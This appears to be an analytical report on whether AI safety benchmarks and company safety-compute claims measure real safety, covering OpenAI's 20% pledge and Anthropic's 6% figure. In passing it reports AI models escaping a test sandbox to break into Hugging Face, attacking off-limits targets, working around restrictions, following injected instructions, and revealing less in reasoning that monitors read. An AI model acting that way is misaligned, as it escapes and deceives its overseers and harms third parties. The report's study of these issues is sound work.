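The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the calibration error squared. The second shrinks as an accurate model becomes more accurate, even if its calibration doesn't improve. Lower is better for both the Brier score and calibration error, but they can rank the same two models differently.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers right | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
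|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The cautious model is perfectly calibrated, but the overconfident one has a much better Brier score because it gets more answers right. Across the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For RMS calibration error it was 20.1%. (They reversed both measures so that a higher score meant better calibration.)

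The contrast was less clear on other question sets. The correlation for RMS calibration error was 38.6% on medical questions and 47.9%, above the paper's 40% threshold, on questions about everyday physical situations. The Brier score still had much higher correlations on both. The Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, but it becomes misleading when a company compares this year's model with last year's.

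### BBQ and the complaint about Google DeepMind

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. Its disambiguated questions include a passage that supplies the answer, which a model should find by reading carefully. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, while scores on the disambiguated questions had a correlation of 76.8%.

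Ren and colleagues say that BBQ's creators clearly presented the disambiguated half as a comparison for the ambiguous one. They complain that "prominent model developers such as Google DeepMind" nevertheless used the disambiguated half as a safety metric and reported higher performance. They cite the same source they give for Google's Gemma models, but quote no passage or score from it.

The complaint is partly reasonable, because a model that reads better will score higher on the disambiguated half whether or not anyone has worked on bias. But the score is still relevant to bias, since a model that relies on a stereotype rather than the passage will get the question wrong. Reporting both halves side by side would be sensible. Presenting a gain on the disambiguated half as safety progress would use the category loosely, but it would be false only if the developer had also misdescribed the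 test or the result. Nothing in the paper suggests that Google DeepMind did so or meant to mislead.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that the problem persisted beyond those models. BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, yet its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Their accuracy figure averages the two halves of BBQ, so it can't show how far the disambiguated questions explain the result. But they point out that poor reasoning can produce wrong answers to the ambiguous questions too.

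### How far the correlation supports the charge

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design tests where that correlation is low. They also ask developers to claim better safety only when it has improved more than capability progress would explain, and to recheck the correlations as training methods change. They think safetywashing comes mainly from people assuming that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies wanting good publicity, and applicants describing capability work as safety to win grants. These explanations are plausible, but the paper has no data on how common any of them is.

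A high correlation between a safety score and general capability shows that the score could rise without safety work. This helps in judging whether larger models would have brought the same benefit anyway. It doesn't show that the measured property is unimportant, or that a particular company did no safety work, since its researchers may have worked hard on a property that larger models would also have improved.

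A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can be misleading. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong summary of the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a benchmark may have a high correlation because it fails to capture the property it was meant to test. A larger model would then score better, but the safety problem would remain. They still advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scale won't solve and leave the rest to capability researchers. That advice is sound only if the benchmark tests the problem well.

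In the comments, shash42 objected that the correlations describe the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training. If so, safety work could have caused the correlation. Choosing models with particular safety training for the comparison could also lower a benchmark's correlation. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish cause and may not hold for later models.

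The results for base models answer part of the objection. Developers have not trained these models to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, but their correlations were still 70.3% for ETHICS, 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 90.5% for QuALITY. Differences in safety training are therefore unlikely to explain most of the high correlations.

But training clearly matters for other benchmarks. The correlation for BBQ Ambiguous was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. For the jailbreak tests, it was between −61.5% and −79.2% among base models, much more negative than among chat models. Base models have usually had little training to refuse requests, so more capable ones are probably better at carrying out harmful requests.

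This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the correlation to test what counts as safety research. adamk wrote that future safety methods should try to tie safety properties to capability, so that every more capable model is also safer. If researchers discovered such a method for resisting jailbreaks and every developer adopted it, the jailbreak benchmark would then correlate highly with capability, and a critic could mistake a safety success for relabeling. Ren and colleagues would instead conclude that researchers could now move on to other problems.

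Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked whether correlation was the right statistic. Suppose four models of increasing capability score 70.1, 70.2, 70.3 and 70.4 on a safety test. The Spearman correlation is 100%, but no company could advertise a gain of 0.1 points as a breakthrough. Safetywashing depends on how much the score rises with capability. The paper gives this slope for TruthfulQA and mentions it for a few other benchmarks, but it mainly reports correlations. adamk accepted that it would have been more natural to discuss how much the scores vary across models.

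A low correlation is even weaker evidence. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would measure nothing, but its correlation with capability would be near zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found many other faults, which they traced partly to weak links between what the tests measure and the risks they are supposed to represent.

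In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) and decides whether each record is unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A high score on that measure therefore doesn't show that a model can tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

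### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Ren and colleagues' calculation on models from 2025 and 2026 using the same capability score. Several later studies examine related questions and together support a more modest version of the original finding.

In the closest study, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. They grouped these benchmarks by subject and compared the rankings within and between subjects, rather than building a single capability score. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. They report that their findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released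 afterwards.

For each pair of benchmarks, they also checked whether two separate ability scores predicted a model's individual answers better than one shared score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, prediction accuracy improved by only 0.012 for pairs of an ethics and a capability benchmark, the same as for pairs of capability benchmarks. It improved by 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested not refusing harmless ones. The ethics benchmarks therefore added little that the capability benchmarks hadn't already measured, while the two kinds of refusal test needed separate scores.

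They also found that a benchmark's scoring method was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it agreed with, especially when an AI model graded the answers. Some of the high correlations in the original 2024 study may therefore reflect similar test formats, since ETHICS, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version and many of the capability tests all ask models to choose among fixed answers. Format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench, which uses an AI model to grade open-ended answers, still had a correlation of 78.7%.

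Wang and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the measure and on the number of models. They compared models' scores on R-Judge and MMLU. The correlation was 0.71 when they counted correct decisions on safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records that a model correctly passed. That second correlation had been 0.85 with their first nine models, before they increased the number to 20.

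Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so the margins of error are wide. If one treats the models as independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and −67% to 3% for BBQ Ambiguous. The high MT-Bench correlation is reliable, but the BBQ Ambiguous correlation could easily be zero. The real margins are probably wider, because eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen 1.5 family and resemble one another.

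Some newer benchmarks try to separate safety from capability by design. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model states what it believes when pressured to say something false and, separately, whether its beliefs are correct. Christiano draws a similar distinction between a model that lacks knowledge and one that has it but doesn't share it. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A company that reported accuracy as honesty would have appeared to make steady progress while its models became less honest on this measure.

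*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models will use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of these ratings as an *alignment* benchmark, and criticised it for its 62.1% correlation with capability. Researchers have therefore used LMArena ratings to measure both safety and the capability that safety is supposed to be distinct from.

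Wang and colleagues also compared models at similar levels of capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA. They tested up to 41 models on two kinds of behaviour: avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, the model's developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in rankings on the first test and 57% on the second. The study included only a few models from each developer, and it can't show whether safety work caused the differences. Still, a company would give readers much better evidence by comparing its model with others of similar capability than by reporting only that its score was higher than last year's.

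## What developers have claimed about safety compute

Reported safety compute measures a company's input rather than its models' performance, so training a larger model doesn't by itself raise the figure, though it can raise some benchmark scores. But only the company can count its own computing jobs, whereas anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark. The best-known claim about safety compute was a promise from OpenAI, worded so loosely that people still disagree about what would have fulfilled it.

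### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, with the goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

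In July 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The words "to date" meant the pledge covered only computing power that OpenAI had already bought or contracted to rent. The announcement gave no amount.

"Over the next four years" is harder to interpret, because running a chip doesn't use it up. OpenAI could reserve a fifth of its 2023 chips for safety throughout the four years. Or it could give safety a fixed amount of chip time, equal to a fifth of what those chips provide in one year. Spread evenly, that would be 5% of the 2023 amount each year. Writing in Fortune, Kahn (2024) quoted a source familiar with the team's work who said nobody had ever told the team which of these OpenAI meant. The source added a third possibility, that the team would get 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the computing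 in the fourth.

To compare how much computing each version would provide, suppose OpenAI's total computing triples every year. If the 2023 amount provides 1 unit in the first year, the company has 3 units in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth, or 40 altogether. Each percentage below is a share of the total computing OpenAI would have had in that year.

| What the pledge provides | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
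|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The 0.2% in the middle row is 0.05 units divided by 27. Under that version of the promise, OpenAI could keep its word in full while using 0.2% of its computing for safety in the final year.

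Tripling is an assumption, though a reasonable one. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about threefold a year. Spending is only a rough guide to the growth in computing, since newer chips usually do more work per dollar. If computing doubled each year, the 5% version would come to 0.6% of the total in year four, and if it quadrupled, to 0.08%.

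OpenAI may also have counted contracts for chips that had not yet arrived as "secured", which would make the pledge larger. Suppose its contracts in July 2023 already guaranteed 1 unit in the first year and 3 in each of the next three. A fifth of those 10 units is 2 units, or 5% of everything the company would use over the four years. That is ten times what the 5%-a-year version provides, but only a quarter of what most people understood the pledge to mean.

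### How the promise grew in the retelling

Even Leike shortened the pledge when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). AIwire gave the pledge's full wording, but other outlets left out parts of it.

The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". This left out "to date", so a reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of everything the company would obtain in that time. In the tripling example, that would be 8 units, ten times the 0.8 units if OpenAI reserved a fifth of its 2023 chips for all four years, and forty times the 0.2 units if the pledge meant a fixed quantity of chip time.

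In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion article in The Information, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to the Superalignment team. He omitted that the 20% was a share of OpenAI's 2023 compute, and OpenAI had pledged it to the problem the team was working on rather than to the team itself. Fortune's headline the following year also referred to 20% of OpenAI's "computing power", although Kahn correctly limited the figure in his first paragraph to the computing power available at the time.

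None of these writers gained anything by exaggerating, and several were critical of OpenAI. OpenAI did benefit, because it got credit for a much bigger commitment than it had made. One online critic argued that OpenAI was partly to blame because it didn't correct the confusion when most people had misunderstood. The complaint is fair, since the statement was loosely worded. But the announcement included the limiting words from the first day, so the complaint isn't evidence that the statement was false.

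### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. The sources said that executives routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew,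 Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

This is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of computing power. Several people gave the same account, and Leike had said part of it publicly. The anonymous sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which OpenAI's exit agreements then threatened to take from former employees who criticised it. They disagreed about timing. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and staff forced Altman's return. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

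The evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge is weaker. After ten months, a team on the 5%-a-year schedule should have received a little over 4% of the 2023 amount. That is far below 20%, so everything Kahn's sources said about the total could be true even if OpenAI was exactly on schedule. Kahn had no figure for how much compute the team received. He also did not report how often executives refused other teams' requests, and a company short of chips will refuse many.

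In 2026, The New Yorker put the team's share of computing at 1 to 2%. If that means 1 to 2% of everything OpenAI had at the time, the team was probably behind even the slower schedule. For example, if the company's total averaged twice its July 2023 level over those months, the team was receiving computing at a yearly rate of 2 to 4% of the July 2023 amount, compared with the 5% it was due.

Until July 2027, the pledge's wording would let OpenAI say it was planning to deliver most of the computing later. But a company with such a plan would normally tell the people waiting for the chips. Kahn's source described a team guessing at what the promise meant, and the online critic objected that OpenAI had denied the team both the computing and any schedule for getting it.

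If the sources are right, OpenAI gave a safety team less compute than the team reasonably expected. This is not relabeling, because the company did not publish a figure that hid the shortfall.

### OpenAI's letter to the senators

Relabeling became a more serious possibility later in 2024. A group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. Altman made the same point on social media.

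| | July 2023 announcement | 2024 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% |
| Base | Computing secured to date | Computing OpenAI had secured |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety |
| Who does the work | Superalignment as the main research effort, with other teams contributing | Safety efforts across the company |
| Period | The next four years | A multi-year period |

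The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", with contributions ranging from new methods to deployment. The sentence containing the pledge committed 20% of compute to solving a problem and did not reserve any of it for the team.

The critic first called the letter "straightforward gaslighting", then clarified that the commitment had been to superintelligence alignment, not to the team itself. This narrower objection is stronger, because OpenAI may have been right about who could use the computing and still have changed what they could use it for. "AI safety" includes work on existing chatbots. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI separated the new team's research from that work, describing it as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT,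 and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks.

Strictly, that sentence was about the team's work, not the 20%, so OpenAI could argue that it did not apply to the computing pledge. That argument is weaker given the announcement's opening summary, which mentioned the new team and promised 20% of the computing "to this effort" in the same sentence. Most readers would conclude that the computing was for research on controlling future systems, done mainly by Superalignment with help from others.

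The change of purpose matters because OpenAI's total computing was growing so quickly. Suppose the company counted its safeguard classifiers toward the pledge, and that they used 4% of all its computing, as in Dean and Larsen's invented company. If total computing was 1 unit in the first year and tripled every year, the classifiers would use 0.04 units in the first year and 0.12 in the second. If the pledge meant a fixed quantity of chip time, it would total 0.2 units over the four years, and OpenAI would reach that about six weeks into the third year without doing any safety research. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, or 0.8 units, the classifiers would cover it about three months into the fourth year.

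OpenAI may not have counted this way, but the example shows how little it would have to do to keep the promise if "safety" includes the routine operation of a popular product. OpenAI's statement that it was upholding its commitment may well be true, but the senators could learn almost nothing from it. They had asked about "its computing resources", apparently meaning the current total. OpenAI answered about the resources it "had secured" and did not point out the difference.

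The company was also coming to see safety work as more closely tied to its products. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. There are respectable arguments for that approach, including Anthropic's view that some safety methods need strong models. But more of the work would be dual-purpose, and a company that counted all of it would report a higher safety share than one that counted only research on superintelligence.

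### Anthropic's week in July 2026

The 6% safety share of research computing mentioned earlier is easier to interpret than a promise because it measures computing Anthropic had already used. The figure comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing. The sample week ran from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

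The denominator excludes the computing Anthropic uses to serve customers, so the 6% can't be compared with a share of all computing without conversion. The more evenly balanced work there is, the more Anthropic's rule for such work lowers the figure. If that work took another 8% of research computing, for example, Anthropic could have reported 14% by counting all of it as safety, or 10% by counting half of it.

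However, the rule applies only when a project is judged to contribute equally to safety and capability. Anthropic's staff still have to judge whether a training method that makes a model both more honest and more useful does slightly more for safety, slightly more for capability, or the same for both. A project judged to do slightly more for safety would presumably count in full, so the rule makes the figure conservative only for ties, and close cases still depend on the staff's judgment.

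The estimate also covers only one week, and the safety share can change from week to week even when the amount of safety work does not. If safety work used 6 units every week and other research normally used 94, a large training run that raised the other research to 180 would lower the safety share to 3.2%. A week when other research fell to 50 units would raise it to 10.7%. EconoTimes called the estimate a snapshot, which is the right way to treat it until Anthropic has published figures for more weeks. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that the company intends to publish its new measures regularly.

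A small percentage can also be a large amount of money. Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If half of that went on research, and the July week was typical, safety work would cost about $1.2 billion a year, nearly three times what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2023. Whether that is enough depends on how difficult the safety problems are and how quickly the other 94% makes them harder, which a safety share doesn't measure.

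Readers cannot yet verify Anthropic's calculation. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff and have them monitor measures like these.

### Three versions of the 12%

News reports agree on the 6% but disagree on what Anthropic's second published figure, 12%, measures. According to Soni and Business Today, it is safety's share of the research carried out by AI. EconoTimes reported that research carried out by AI accounted for 12% of Anthropic's research computing, which would make the figure a measure of automation, not safety.

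Suppose Anthropic's research used 1,000 units of computing that week, 60 of them for safety. If AI carried out research using 250 units, then on Soni's account 30 of those went to safety. The other 30 units of safety work came out of the remaining 750, so safety's share of the research done by AI would be 12%, three times its 4% share of the rest. On EconoTimes' account, AI carried out research using 120 units, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them went to safety.

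The figures alone don't show which account is right. Soni's is possible if AI-run research used no more than half the research computing, since 12% of any larger share would exceed the 6% total. EconoTimes' version could also be right. It reported that Anthropic had discussed limiting the share of computing available to AI research agents, and anyone proposing such a limit would want to know the agents' current share. Soni's account is more likely because Business Today reported the same thing in different words, though the two reports are not fully independent because both relied on the same company post.

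Ghaffary's Bloomberg article changed the labels, as described earlier, and also combined the two numbers into a single range. If the 12% applies only to research carried out by AI, Anthropic's overall safety share is 6%, but a reader who saw the range would naturally assume the share was between the two, perhaps around 9%.

EconoTimes mistakenly removed a favourable safety figure, while Bloomberg's mistaken range made Anthropic look more generous. The company's critics and supporters could each quote a respectable article and be wrong about what Anthropic had measured. The 6% figure is safer to use in any comparison.

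### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI announced another 20% figure, unrelated to its 2023 pledge. Earlier that summer, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking skills had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused some training and introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

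A job that would have needed 100 units of computing now needs about 120, and the extra 20 units, about one-sixth of the new total, go to monitoring. Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of the company's work the system covers.

| Share of OpenAI's other computing that is monitored | Monitoring as a share of all computing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
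| 5% | 1.0% |

The top row is only for comparison, because Constantin described a system for just the riskiest work. A headline that changed "20% compute overhead" to "20% of compute for safety" could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

Monitoring also belongs with safeguard operations rather than research, even though the system watches OpenAI's own models in training and testing instead of customers' conversations. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing, a modest sign that the company regards it as a cost of running risky experiments and not as a product feature. Reporting the overhead as a safety expense seems fair.

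Monitoring compute would be a poor measure of how much OpenAI cares about safety relative to capability, because it rises with capability work. If the company doubled its riskiest training, monitoring at a fixed 20% would also double. OpenAI could then truthfully announce that it had doubled its compute for safety monitoring, even though the increase came only from having twice as much dangerous work to monitor.

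During the pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. If it had published a safety share for those two weeks, the percentage would probably have looked unusually high, partly because there was less capability work in the denominator. The rest of the increase would have depended on whether OpenAI classified the smaller training jobs as safety research. That classification is defensible if the company ran them to test safeguards, but harder to defend if it also used the resulting models.

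### Which figures can be compared

| Claim | Counted as safety | Divided by | Period | Who did the counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge | Superintelligence alignment, later "AI safety" | Computing secured by July 2023 | Four years, ending July 2027 | OpenAI, with no published total |
| Anthropic's 6% | Safety work, with ties counted as capability | Research computing | July 13–20, 2026 | Anthropic |
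| Anthropic's 12%, as Soni reported it | The same | Computing for research carried out by AI | The same week | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's monitoring overhead | Monitoring of its riskiest work | Computing used by the work it monitors | From August 2026 | OpenAI |

These percentages all have different denominators, so they don't give a valid ranking of the companies. Comparing OpenAI's two 20% figures with Anthropic's 6% would suggest that OpenAI does more than three times as much safety work, which the underlying claims don't support.

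Anthropic's week fell in July 2026, at the start of the fourth year of OpenAI's pledge. If OpenAI's computing had tripled annually, the pledge would have required between 0.2% and 0.7% of its total for that year, or about 2% if the pledge included the growing contracts in the earlier example. Anthropic's 6% is about 3.3% of all its computing, on the earlier assumption about research's share. So by 2026 even a generous version of OpenAI's pledge would probably have required less than Anthropic reported doing under a stricter counting rule. But this rough comparison sets one company's minimum obligation against another's result. OpenAI may have done far more than it promised, and it has not published a comparable measurement.

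The most useful comparison will be between Anthropic's July figure and its later ones, if the company keeps the same rule and denominator. A rise from 6% to 9% over several months would then be informative, even if outsiders disagreed with Anthropic's definition of safety work. Comparing companies would require them to agree on a method. Business Today reported that Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar data and accepts that no standard methodology exists.

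Of these claims, only OpenAI's 2024 letter gives much reason to suspect relabeling. After critics accused the company of breaking its promise, it replaced a narrow category with a broad one that made the promise much easier to keep. But the evidence does not establish relabeling. That would require showing that OpenAI counted work whose main purpose was capability, reliability or product quality, and the company has never listed the projects it counted. Counting useful safeguard operations would breach the 2023 wording as most people understood it, but it would not be relabeling capability work as safety.

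The account of the Superalignment team is better evidence of an unmet expectation than of a mislabeled project. Anthropic's counting rule makes relabeling less likely, although its staff could still misjudge individual projects. OpenAI presented its monitoring overhead as monitoring. OpenAI could resolve most of the argument about its pledge when the four years end in July 2027. It would need to publish how much computing it had secured in July 2023, how much it had since used for safety, and which projects it counted, with job records that an outside auditor could check.

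## Transparency reports and staff counts

OpenAI has not listed the projects behind its computing pledge, but AI companies publish long documents about the safety of their models. The most detailed is usually the system card, which describes how a developer tested a new model and what safeguards it added. System cards contain test results but no budgets, so nobody can use them to calculate the share of a company's resources that goes to safety. They do show what else a company presents alongside its safety claims.

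### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects from hacking to medical advice. Here is a selection of its measures, sorted by main purpose. The percentages are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | Harm reduction |
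| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | Harm reduction |
| Obeying improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% | Harm reduction |
| Falling for hidden malicious instructions within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | Harm reduction and product quality |
| Finding and exploiting unknown security flaws | Below "Critical" | "Critical" | Dangerous-capability testing |
| Controlling what its written reasoning reveals | Less able | More able | Dangerous-capability testing |
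| Score on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers | 60.5 | 64.7 | Mostly product quality |
| Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | More | Substantially fewer | Mostly product quality |
| Refusing harmless requests | More often | Less often | Product quality |

One hacking test produced both a safety result and a capability result. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges, and planted a second target in the surrounding test software. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone even if it repeatedly fails the assigned problem. Sol attacked it in more than half of the runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI warned that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

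The medical score is harder to classify as capability or safety. OpenAI describes HealthBench Professional as a test of "model capability and safety" for clinicians. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. After this adjustment, Astra's 4.2-point lead over Sol could come from better medical knowledge, clearer writing or fewer dangerous omissions.

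OpenAI's hallucination test has a similar limitation. OpenAI reruns conversations in which users had reported a factual error, then records whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Neither measure shows whether the model knew the right answer, which was Christiano's test for an alignment problem. OpenAI comes closer to measuring this with another test, in which it gives the model a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and records whether the model admits this in its final answer. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI argues that a model that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise, and that is a good reason to treat this kind of honesty as safety.

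Some product-quality measures belong in a safety document because they help readers interpret the other measures. A model that refused every request would do very well on a test of harmful answers, so readers also need to know how often it refuses harmless requests.

The card gives little support to the charge of relabeling. OpenAI opened it with seven points it considered most important about the safety of the launch. These don't include medical scores or factual errors, which have their own headings further down. OpenAI's separate safety evaluations hub makes less of a distinction. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the hub lists hallucinations beside harmful content and jailbreaks. At most, this shows that the hub's safety category is loose. Publishing an error rate on a safety page doesn't show why the company put it there, or that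 the company counted the engineers who lowered it as safety researchers.

### Results that need a second look

Even a correctly categorized safety measure can overstate progress. The fall in misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 3.4%, mentioned earlier, comes from a computer-use test that left out the instructions users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. With those instructions, the rate fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra, an improvement of 5 percentage points instead of 15.4. OpenAI published both pairs of figures. The smaller improvement is closer to what customers will notice, though the larger one is better evidence about the model's own tendencies.

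OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and found about 53% fewer signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra than with Sol. It identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning, which could explain part of the drop. Astra also did better on the hacking test, which is based on what the models did, so less revealing reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

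### What Anthropic lists under its commitments

Anthropic publishes a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments to governments and industry groups. In the July 23, 2026 version, Anthropic described tests for weapons risks, misuse classifiers and outside evaluations of its models. It also described Claude for Small Business, which helps with payroll and chasing invoices, and promised to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Claude for Enterprise, a product for large organisations, appears under education and professional development.

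Anthropic gave dollar amounts for several charitable and economic programmes but not for safety research. The amounts were $200 million for a partnership with the Gates Foundation, $150 million for a fellowship scheme and $200 million for research on AI's economic effects.

Anthropic presents the page as a list of commitments, some of which concern business and education. For example, it links the section containing Claude for Enterprise to the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Listing a product as a way of keeping a business pledge isn't relabeling, but anyone who treated the whole page as a list of safety work would badly overcount.

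Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, is narrower. The company sorts the work into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and the October 2026 version has five goals with dates.

| Goal | Anthropic's heading | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Improve many parts of the company's security | Security | Security engineering |
| Automate investigations of attacks that misuse its models | Safeguards | Safeguard operations, with some research |
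| Record and monitor critical AI development inside the company | Cross-cutting | Safeguard operations and security |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | Policy | Policy |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | Policy | Policy |

Alignment has no dated goal because Anthropic retired the previous one that month. Part of that goal was to check training data against the written principles for Claude's behaviour, and the company said the check had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching. Anthropic is reconsidering which alignment goals would be useful. The lack of a dated goal doesn't mean alignment research stopped, because Anthropic uses the roadmap largely for goals that need many departments to work together, and a research team can often proceed without that coordination.

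A goal Anthropic completed in October is a better example of safety research. The company built an automated system to attack its own filters against biological weapons requests, then compared it with the people it had paid to find weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. All of this work may reduce risk, but someone who reads "safety roadmap" as "safety research plan" will misunderstand what most of the staff involved are doing.

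Outside groups could survey companies for the missing figures, but they can't compel an answer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, sends AI companies a questionnaire and gives the replies to a panel that grades the companies' safety efforts. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), 22 of the 34 questions concern whistleblowing and outside testing. The institute asked companies not to include confidential information and let them skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient, so a company that considers its safety staffing or spending confidential can leave it out. When the institute asked about outside testing, Anthropic referred it to the company's system cards and commitments page, so part of the evidence the panel received was already public.

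### The Glass.ai count

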